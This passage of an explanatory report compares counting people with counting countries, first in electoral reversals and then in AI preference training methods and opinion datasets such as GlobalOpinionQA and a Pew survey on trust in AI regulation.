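The small increases among Republicans in the YouGov survey could easily be due to chance. Democrats penalized a reversal just as much when their own candidate benefited from it, so they weren't simply objecting to the other side's victory. The penalty was more than twice as large among Democrats who knew a lot about politics as among those who knew little, at least for a one-point loss.

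The size of the popular-vote defeat hardly mattered. This supports Merlin's view that the public cares more about whether a reversal happens than about how many people it overrules. Rules that make reversals smaller but more frequent could therefore damage trust more, even if they have a lower mean majority deficit.

Carey and colleagues suggest that Democrats may be more sensitive to reversals because they lost both recent ones. Republicans may also value equal votes less, as other surveys cited in the paper indicate. The experiments can't separate these explanations, since no living American has seen a Republican win the popular vote and lose the presidency.

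Friedman studied reactions to actual reversals in the United States in 2000 and 2016 and in Canada in 2019 and 2021. After any election, the losing side's voters tend to be less satisfied with democracy than the winner's. Friedman found that reversals widen this gap in both countries by making the losing side's voters even less satisfied.

The 2016 reversal also increased support for democracy among Trump's voters, which is harder to explain. Friedman considers whether they confused democracy with getting the result they wanted, or whether the increase reflects political polarization.

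These studies measure whether people see a result as rightful, which is different from whether it is. If acceptance made a result legitimate, the same president could be legitimate among Republicans and illegitimate among Democrats, and those verdicts could switch if the parties' fortunes changed. People can also accept an unfair rule because they are used to it or because it helps their side.

The argument from consent is hard to maintain if many citizens reject the rule and have no practical way to change it. After the reversals of 1978 and 1981, New Zealanders used a referendum to replace their electoral system with a proportional one. But in the United States, the party that has benefited from recent reversals controls enough states to block a constitutional amendment.

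## Do AI training methods pool people or count groups first?

The usual method of training an AI system on human preferences pools everyone's judgments. Some newer methods first calculate a score for each group, such as a country, and then combine the scores. None of them takes a majority vote of countries, but they can still choose a different answer than pooling would, and one version unintentionally produces the same result as a country vote.

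### From comparisons to a reward

Developers often train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They start by fine-tuning a language model on good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which scores answers. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version.

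The reward model usually assumes that a person prefers answer X to answer Y with probability

σ(r(X) − r(Y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(X) and r(Y) are the two scores. Training looks for the scores that make the observed comparisons most likely, by minimizing the average of

−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

over all comparisons. Nothing in this formula depends on where a person lives.

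Suppose country i supplies a share n_i of the comparisons, and a fraction p_i of them favor X. As Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF*, the best single reward then satisfies

σ(r(X) − r(Y)) = Σ n_i p_i.

X scores higher when this sum is above 1/2, so with two answers and enough data, the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that wins the pooled count. If each citizen in the five-country example makes one comparison, B scores higher because it has 60% of the votes.

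The last step of training exaggerates that lead. If β is the strength of the penalty, and the original model gave A and B equally often, the optimal trained model gives B with odds of (60/40)^(1/β) to 1. With β = 0.1, it gives B about 98% of the time. RLHF is therefore close to winner-take-all, but it discards the size of the lead only once, after adding up all the comparisons.

### Combining the countries' rewards

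A group-wise method fits a separate reward r_i for each group and then combines these rewards into one score for each answer y. The main options are:

- the average, Σ w_i r_i(y), where w_i is the weight of group i;
- the worst group's reward, min r_i(y);
- a *log-sum-exp* formula, (1/α) log((1/N) Σ exp(α r_i(y))), where N is the number of groups.

The log-sum-exp family comes from *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which applies it to individual people. It includes the other two options as special cases, becoming the plain average as α approaches 0 and the lowest reward as α goes to minus infinity. Large positive values of α favor whichever group likes the answer most.

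Averaging people's rewards within each country, then averaging across countries and weighting each by its share of the population, gives the same result as averaging over everyone. The results can differ only if the weights don't match population shares or some step is nonlinear.

Fitting a reward to comparisons is a nonlinear step. It turns a country's share p_i into *log-odds*,

r_i(X) − r_i(Y) = log(p_i/(1 − p_i)),

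which is 0 at 50%, 1.1 at 75% and 3.9 at 98%. The table shows what happens in two cases with three equal countries. To apply the worst-country rule, it takes a country's reward for an answer to be the logarithm of that answer's share there.

| Rule | X has 95%, 45% and 45% | X has 2%, 75% and 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled count | X, with 61.7% | X, with 50.7% |
| Majority of countries | Y, by 2 to 1 | X, by 2 to 1 |
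| Average of log-odds | X, at +0.85 | Y, at −0.57 |
| Worst country | X, whose lowest share is 45% to Y's 5% | Y, whose lowest share is 25% to X's 2% |

The left-hand column shows an ordinary reversal, in which Y wins two countries narrowly and loses the third heavily. Averaging the rewards avoids the reversal because log-odds reflect the size of each majority. In the right-hand column, X wins both the count of people and the count of countries, but averaging the rewards chooses Y. The country where X has 2% contributes −3.9, which outweighs the two contributions of +1.1 from the others.

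With the rewards defined as in the table, Park and colleagues' formula gives the pooled count when α = 1 and the average of log-odds when α = 0. In the right-hand case, X wins only if α is between about 0.84 and 2.27. In the left-hand case, X wins for every α, so the formula cannot reproduce the vote by countries.

The problem arises because the method averages one way within countries and another way between them. The log-sum-exp formula, with g(x) = exp(αx), is one of Chambers's averages that give the same result however people are grouped, as long as the same α applies within and between countries and each country is weighted by population. Fitting each country's reward to its pooled comparisons amounts to using α = 1 within countries, but averaging the log-odds then uses α = 0 between them.

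Averaging log-odds also gives nearly unanimous countries a lot of influence. If nobody in one country chose X, that country's log-odds for X would be minus infinity, and it could veto X however many other countries wanted it. In practice, limited training keeps the rewards finite. But 98% agreement doesn't mean that people feel strongly, since they might all have only a mild preference for the same answer.

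*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) gives a similar example with three AI models that learn from one another. One model has a quarter of the influence and prefers X by 6 points of reward. The other two share the remaining influence and prefer Y by 1 point. The weighted rewards total 1.5 for X and 0.75 for Y, so X wins. If only the probability of winning a comparison counts, the preference for X can add at most 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, while the preferences for Y add 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17, so Y wins.

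People who know that the strength of their preferences counts may also exaggerate it. In an example from Park and colleagues, one person assigns 60% to one answer and 40% to another, while everyone else assigns them 20% and 80%. The rule takes the lowest figure for each answer and rescales the two to add up to 100%, which gives the first answer 33%. If the one person reports 87% and 13% instead, the first answer gets 60%, as that person wanted, however many others there are. In a simple majority vote between two options, lying never helps. Park and colleagues propose charging people for the effect their reports have on others, which would be hard to arrange for ordinary annotators.

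### Protecting the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues developed worst-group training because a single shared reward fits small groups badly. They prove that the shared reward must differ from a group's own reward by at least a certain amount, which grows as the group's share of the data falls and as its preferences become more distinctive.

In one test, the language model GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the reward model predicted 71.6% of the first group's choices but only 42.0% of the second's, which is worse than a coin toss.

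An alternative to ordinary RLHF is *max-min* training, which chooses the language model whose lowest expected reward across groups is as high as possible. The resulting model's answers beat the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons judged by the first group's tastes and 60.0% of those judged by the second's. The corresponding figures for ordinary RLHF were 56.0% and 52.0% with equal groups, and 55.1% and 45.1% with a ten-to-one split. These results come from 50 test prompts and simulated people, so they are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a prediction of its effect on real users.

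Max-min training doesn't count groups' votes either. Suppose a country's reward for an answer is the share of its people who prefer it, and ignore the penalty for changing the model. A model that gives X and Y equally often then earns exactly 1/2 in every country. Giving one answer more often lowers the reward in any country where most people prefer the other. So whenever countries disagree, the best max-min policy is to give each answer half the time, even if 99 countries prefer X and one prefers Y.

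If the model must give a single answer, the winner can depend on where we set zero for each country's rewards, which is arbitrary. We can learn only the differences between a country's rewards from comparisons, so adding a constant to all of that country's rewards fits the data equally well. In the 95%, 45% and 45% case, X won under the worst-country rule. But if we set every country's reward for Y to 0, X gets 2.94, −0.20 and −0.20. Its worst reward is then below 0, so Y wins. Anyone who compares rewards across countries needs a reason for putting them on a particular scale.

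Max-min training also needs groups, and Chakraborty and colleagues group people by their choices rather than by country. Their algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the models and repeats. It would sort the fifteen citizens in the five-country example into a group of six for A and a group of nine for B, and max-min training would ignore the difference in size.

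*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also targets the worst-served group, but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The method gives more weight during training to groups whose preferences the model predicts badly. The prompt also names the group, so the model can learn to give A to Country 1 and B to Country 4. In that setting, the method mainly determines how much effort goes into learning each group's views, and it doesn't have to choose between them.

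Ramesh and colleagues admit that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance. *MPO* (2025) adds that max-min training is unstable because it has to balance competing goals, and expensive because it requires training several reward models.

### Treating each country as one participant

In *federated learning*, participants keep their data and send only results to a central server. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treats countries as the participants and uses data from 2,554 multiple-choice questions in international opinion surveys.

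A small language model, Gemma-2B-it, predicted how a typical group would divide among the answers to a question, such as whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union. For each country, a separate program estimated the actual percentages and scored the prediction against them. A server then combined the scores into one reward, counting every country equally regardless of population.

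Srewa and colleagues compared four rules for combining country scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, taking the highest, and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly so far. The choice of rule often made little difference. When the reward was cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of percentages line up, all four rules ended with the same average error (0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1) and the same error for the worst-served country (0.06).

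When the model had to rank the answers instead, one version of the adaptive rule had an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.58 under plain averaging. But its score for the worst-served country was lower, at 0.45 compared with 0.47. The paper's discussion reports that the adaptive rule had the best worst-country result in this test, apparently because the average of 0.61 was quoted by mistake.

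How a prediction is scored can matter more than how the scores are combined. One score that Srewa and colleagues use is the *Wasserstein distance*, which for two answers is the gap between the predicted share for X and the country's actual share. The prediction with the smallest average gap is the median of the countries' shares. For shares of 95%, 45% and 45%, the median is 45%, so the model with the best average score would predict that Y leads, although 61.7% of the people prefer X.

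Averaging this score picks the same winner as a majority vote among an odd number of equally weighted countries, because the median country decides both. Under another score in the study, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the ideal prediction is the mean, 61.7%, which matches the pooled count when the countries have equal populations.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) developed their adaptive rule further in *APPA*, which keeps a running average of each country's past scores so that one bad round doesn't change the weights too much. They tested three models with between 0.6 and 3 billion parameters, far smaller than leading chatbots. The worst-served group's score was up to 28% higher than under plain averaging. On the international questions, the adaptive rule had the best average and worst-country scores for all three models when they predicted percentages. On American survey questions,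 however, the smallest model averaged 0.780 with the adaptive rule, lower than the 0.823 it averaged when trained on the worst group's score.

The paper's average gives every country the same weight, so a country gains no advantage from having a large population. The paper warns that plain averaging favors majority groups, but this average favors any bloc of countries with similar views, which may contain most of the world's people or very few.

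These experiments measure how closely a model matches each country and how evenly it serves them. They don't show how often the leading answer would change if every person counted equally. A model can match all countries about equally well and still put first the answer that only a minority of people prefer when all countries are pooled.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tested the effect of changing the pool of annotators instead of the method of counting. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and recorded whether most of them judged it harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent annotators flipped the majority label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent ones flipped it for 11. Majority labels can therefore depend on who is in the pool, but this is not a reversal in the electoral sense,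 because both labels come from counting individuals.

### Is pooling neutral?

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every training objective for preferences is implicitly a rule for making collective decisions. It therefore rejects the idea that the pooled result is the truth and any departure from it is an error.

The pool consists of comparisons rather than people. Someone who makes a thousand comparisons has a thousand times the influence of someone who makes one, and a country's weight depends on how many annotators the developers hired there. In the case with 95%, 45% and 45%, X wins only if the first country supplies more than 10% of the comparisons. If a company recruited too few people there to reach that share, Y would win the pooled count as well as the count by country.

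With more than two answers, the pooled reward doesn't follow the majority either. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a reward model fitted to people with different preferences ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. If annotators had the preferences in the earlier nine-voter example and compared every pair equally often, the reward model would score A highest, although B is the Condorcet winner.

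If people don't compare every pair equally often, the result can change again. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a Condorcet cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With the same preferences, the fitted reward puts A first if the dataset has no comparisons between C and A, and B first if it has none between A and B.

Grouping by country isn't neutral either, because both approaches require a decision about whose judgments count and how much. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work that calls the choice normative for this reason. The argument from equality still supports the pooled count, but only if developers give people equal weight, which they don't do by counting the total number of comparisons.

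### Separate models for countries or people

Another option is to train a separate reward model for each group instead of looking for a single answer. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) does this for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. It starts from a general reward model and removes most of the comparisons on which that model already agrees with a country's annotators. It then gives less weight to the remaining comparisons with the largest disagreements.

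The smaller of two general models predicted the countries' preferences with an average accuracy of 58.6% before the extra training, 62.1% after ordinary training on each country's data and 63.4% with the new method. The larger model already averaged 62.6% before the extra training, which left little room for improvement. It reached 62.9% after ordinary training and 63.0% with the best version of the new method.

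The weighting is also debatable. At the method's default setting, a comparison gets a weight of 0.82 if the general model gives a 55% chance to the answer that a country's annotator rejected, and 0.11 if it gives that answer a 90% chance. Oh and colleagues want to limit the effect of mistakes and harmful views, but the rule also gives the least weight to a country's opinions where they differ most from the general model's. A model meant to represent Chile could miss the most distinctive Chilean opinions.

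Training a separate model for each country avoids choosing one winner for the world, but it still pools the people within each country. Oh and colleagues warn that national figures can hide minorities within a country.

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that models should adapt to individuals instead. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a single reward favors directness, and the other 40% needlessly get a worse assistant. Gârbacea cites results on the LaMP personalization benchmark, where personalized models did 15% to 30% better than models that treated everyone alike.

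This argument is convincing for things like tone, length and technical detail. One person can get a short answer while another gets a long one, so they don't need to vote on it. In the five-country example, the six people who prefer A and the nine who prefer B could all get their choice.

Personalization works less well when the answer one person gets affects others, as when someone asks for help with a cyberattack. Gârbacea accepts that personalization could also trap people in filter bubbles or make them easier to manipulate, and proposes allowing it only within safety limits that apply to everyone. People disagree about where those limits should be, and limits that apply to everyone can't be personalized. Developers who consult the public about them therefore still have to decide whether to count people or countries.

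## What is lost when an AI system sees only country-level summaries?

Detecting a reversal requires data that can give both the pooled count and the count of countries. Much of the opinion data that AI researchers use can give only the count of countries, because it consists of *country-level summaries*, which are figures or labels that stand for a country's people.

### Four kinds of summary

The five-country example shows what each kind of summary keeps.

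| What the data give for each country | In the example | What anyone can compute | Can it reveal a reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full counts | 2–1, 2–1, 2–1, 0–3, 0–3 | Pooled count and count of countries | Yes |
| Percentages for A, with populations | 67%, 67%, 67%, 0%, 0%, with 3 people each | Pooled count and count of countries | Yes |
| Percentages for A alone | 67%, 67%, 67%, 0%, 0% | Count of countries and unweighted average | No |
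| Majority answer alone | A, A, A, B, B | Count of countries | No |

Percentages alone leave out the countries' populations, which the pooled result depends on. If the first three countries had 30 citizens each instead of three, the percentages would be the same, but A would win the pooled count with 60 of 96 votes.

Majority answers lose even more information. If the five countries were large and equal in size, with labels A, A, A, B, B, A's pooled share could be anywhere from just over 30% to just under 80%. Knowing the populations doesn't help. If the countries labeled A have a share s of all the people, A's pooled share can be anywhere from about s/2 to about (1 + s)/2, and that range includes 50% unless all the labels are the same. A reversal is impossible when all the labels are the same, and that is the only case in which either of the last two summaries is enough to determine whether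 one occurred.

When a question has three or more answers, labelling each country with its most popular answer can leave out the one that is most popular overall. Suppose two countries with equal populations split 50–40–10 and 10–40–50 among answers A, B and C. B leads overall with 40%, but the labels are A and C.

### The main dataset and its format

Many AI papers on national opinion use GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues built it from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey for their 2023 paper, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. The paper gives the number of questions as 2,556, but later papers usually give 2,554.

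For each question, the share of country c that chose answer o is

P_c(o) = n_(o,c) / n_c,

where n_(o,c) is the number of respondents there who chose the answer and n_c is the number who answered the question. The division removes the number of respondents. According to Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA*, the file has four columns: the question, the answer options, the percentages for each country and which of the two surveys the question came from. It therefore keeps the size of each majority, but has no column for sample sizes, populations, survey years or individual answers.

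This did not harm the original study, which compared a model's answers with those of one country at a time to see whose opinions they most resembled, but it causes problems when someone combines the countries. Durmus and colleagues also acknowledge that averaging within a country hides disagreement there.

Later papers often give country-level summaries equal weight. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) reports an "equal-country" score for 15 countries, one of which has only 42 usable questions. Srewa and colleagues count every country equally in their reported averages, although their adaptive training rule doesn't. They train on a model's predictions of each country's answers because the survey data have gaps.

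The version of the data in *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) has 2,088 questions and 28,763 country-question pairs, so the average question covers about 14 countries. "Most countries" can therefore refer to a different set of countries from one question to the next.

As a baseline, Srewa and colleagues also trained models on a single label per question, the most frequent response across all groups. This training made one small model better at predicting the percentages but worse at ranking answers in the order each country prefers, lowering its ranking score from 0.461 to 0.339. A model can learn from such a label which answer comes first, but not how the others compare.

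Some survey questions shouldn't be pooled across countries. For example, whether a statement describes "your country" well is a different question in every country. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) removed questions like this from its sample of GlobalOpinionQA.

### Datasets that keep individual answers

Several newer datasets record what each person chose. PRISM, which Oh and colleagues used for their country-specific reward models, links people's ratings of chatbot answers to their demographic details. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released the Community Alignment dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. It has 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers.

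With individual records, researchers can regroup people by whatever demographic details were collected. They can also check whether the same people keep losing, as in Anscombe's paradox, which they can't do with separate percentages for each question. But individual records don't make a sample representative of the world. Several countries had so few participants that Oh and colleagues had to leave them out, and *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people, all in Britain or the United States.

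### One survey question, counted several ways

In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) gives the percentages. The table groups "a lot" and "some" as trust, and "not too much" and "none" as distrust. Its population figures are approximate values for 2025 from outside the survey.

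| | Population (millions) | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,464 | 64% | 17% |
| United States | 347 | 44% | 47% |
| Indonesia | 286 | 54% | 33% |
| Nigeria | 238 | 79% | 11% |
| Brazil | 213 | 35% | 45% |
| Mexico | 132 | 24% | 60% |
| Other 19 countries, pooled by population | 924 | 38% | 47% |

Distrust leads in 16 countries and trust in nine. But when countries are weighted by population, the result reverses and trust leads by a wide margin, 52% to 32%.

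| Method | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|
| One country, one vote | 9 countries | 16 countries |
| Average of the 25 percentages | 42% | 45% |
| Weighted by sample size, if the 24 samples outside the US were equal | 42% | 45% |
| Weighted by population | 52% | 32% |
| Weighted by population, without India | 44% | 42% |

India has about 40% of the people in these countries, so it strongly affects the result. Without India, trust still leads, but only narrowly. Counting only adults, as the survey did, could change the winner because Nigeria, where trust is highest, has an unusually young population.

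Weighting by sample size counts every respondent once. The US sample had 3,605 people and the other 24 samples had 28,333 in total. If those 24 were equal in size, distrust would lead. But if India's sample had more than about 2,800 people and the other 23 split the rest equally, trust would lead. The leading answer would then depend on how many people the pollsters interviewed in India, which is no reason to prefer either answer.

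Pew's headline figures, 37% trust and 48% distrust, are medians across 25 countries. They correctly describe the middle country, but a reader could easily take them for percentages of all the people in those countries, and an AI system trained on the headline could make the same mistake.

Respondents answered the same question about China and the European Union, and there the two counts agree. Distrust of China and trust in the EU are the majority view both in most countries and in the pooled opinion. Respondents also said whether they trust their own country, but pooling those answers would combine Indians' views of India with Greeks' views of Greece.

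One reversal in three comparable questions doesn't show how common reversals are. No published study appears to have measured how often the pooled and country-first answers differ in GlobalOpinionQA or similar data. Such a study would be easy, since anyone can look up populations for the countries in the file and compare the two results for each question.

### Wrong majorities from small samples

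A survey can also give a country the wrong label by chance. Suppose 51% of a country's people choose A, and a pollster interviews 1,000 of them at random. The share for A in the sample has a standard error of

√(0.51 × 0.49 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

The true lead over 50% is only one point, or 0.63 standard errors, so the sample shows a majority for B about a quarter of the time.

| True share for A | Chance of the wrong majority with 1,000 respondents |
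|---|---|
| 51% | 26% |
| 52% | 10% |
| 53% | 3% |
| 55% | less than 0.1% |

Cutting the chance of a wrong label from 26% to 5% would take almost 6,800 respondents. The World Values Survey's seventh wave covers 66 countries, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). If ten of them were truly at 51% on some question, samples of 1,000 would give two or three the wrong label on average.

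These errors matter most in the cases that produce reversals, because a side that wins most countries with few votes overall wins them narrowly. Suppose A has 51% support in three equal-sized countries and 20% in two others of the same size. A wins by three countries to two, but surveys of 1,000 people per country would identify the winner correctly in all three close countries only about 40% of the time. The rest of the time, they would show B winning among both countries and people, and nobody would notice the reversal. The pooled estimate, with A at about 39%, would almost never show the wrong side ahead.

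Pooling by population also reduces precision. If Pew interviewed 1,000 people in each of its 25 countries, India's sample would carry about 40% of the weight, and the pooled figure would be only about as precise as a simple random sample of 5,100 people, despite the 25,000 interviews.

Real errors are often larger than the formula gives, because pollsters give extra weight to people their samples underrepresent. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that this weighting noticeably widened the margins of error in India and South Africa, where a small group of less educated respondents got large weights. But sampling error is unlikely to explain the count of countries in the Pew question, since four of the 16 would have to switch sides.

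### Countries, languages or regions?

AI researchers don't always group people by country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) groups survey answers by language, or by language and country together. *CARE* (2025) collected preferences from native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, most of them international students, who may differ from people who stayed at home. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) evaluates a model whose groups include Germans, US Americans, Latin Americans and Middle Easterners, so with one vote per group, Germany would count as much as all of Latin America.

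*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) scores AI models' answers in different languages and then gives each country the average score of its official languages. The calculation doesn't use population. Countries with the same official language get the same score, so a widely shared language counts many times in an average over countries.

These choices affect the result of the Pew question. If we pool the people in each of the survey's six regions, distrust leads in four regions and trust in two. If we instead average the countries in each region, distrust and trust lead in three each. The Middle East switches from distrust to trust because the survey includes only two countries there: Turkey, where distrust leads by 43 points, and Israel, where trust leads by 48 but far fewer people live.

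### Minorities inside a country

Any national figure also hides disagreement within the country. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) combined surveys of 1.14 million people and placed respondents on four political scales. Between 58% and 88% of the variation in their views was within countries, depending on the scale. Israel and South Korea have almost the same average on social liberalism, but Israelis' views are more than two and a half times as spread out.

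People's preferences about chatbots follow a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers that reflected different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. In every country, substantial numbers favored each kind.

Percentages at least show how large a minority is, though not who belongs to it. In the Pew survey, trust is 44% among Americans overall, 54% among Republicans and people who lean Republican, and 36% among Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Labeling the United States "distrust" would misdescribe most of the Republican group.

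### Keeping both counts

The easiest safeguard is to store how many people in each country chose each answer, along with the survey year, the population and any survey weights. Where privacy allows, individual records are even better, because others can later group people differently.

Developers can then report the count of countries and the population-weighted count together. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) shows that the weighting is practical. It adjusted each of its 13 national samples to match the local population, then weighted the countries by size.

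Anyone who reduces a survey question to a single training label should first flag it if the country count and the population-weighted count disagree, or if sampling error could change the majority in enough countries to change the winning answer. For the Pew question, a label of "distrust" would need a note that it is based on a count of countries and that the population-weighted answer is "trust".
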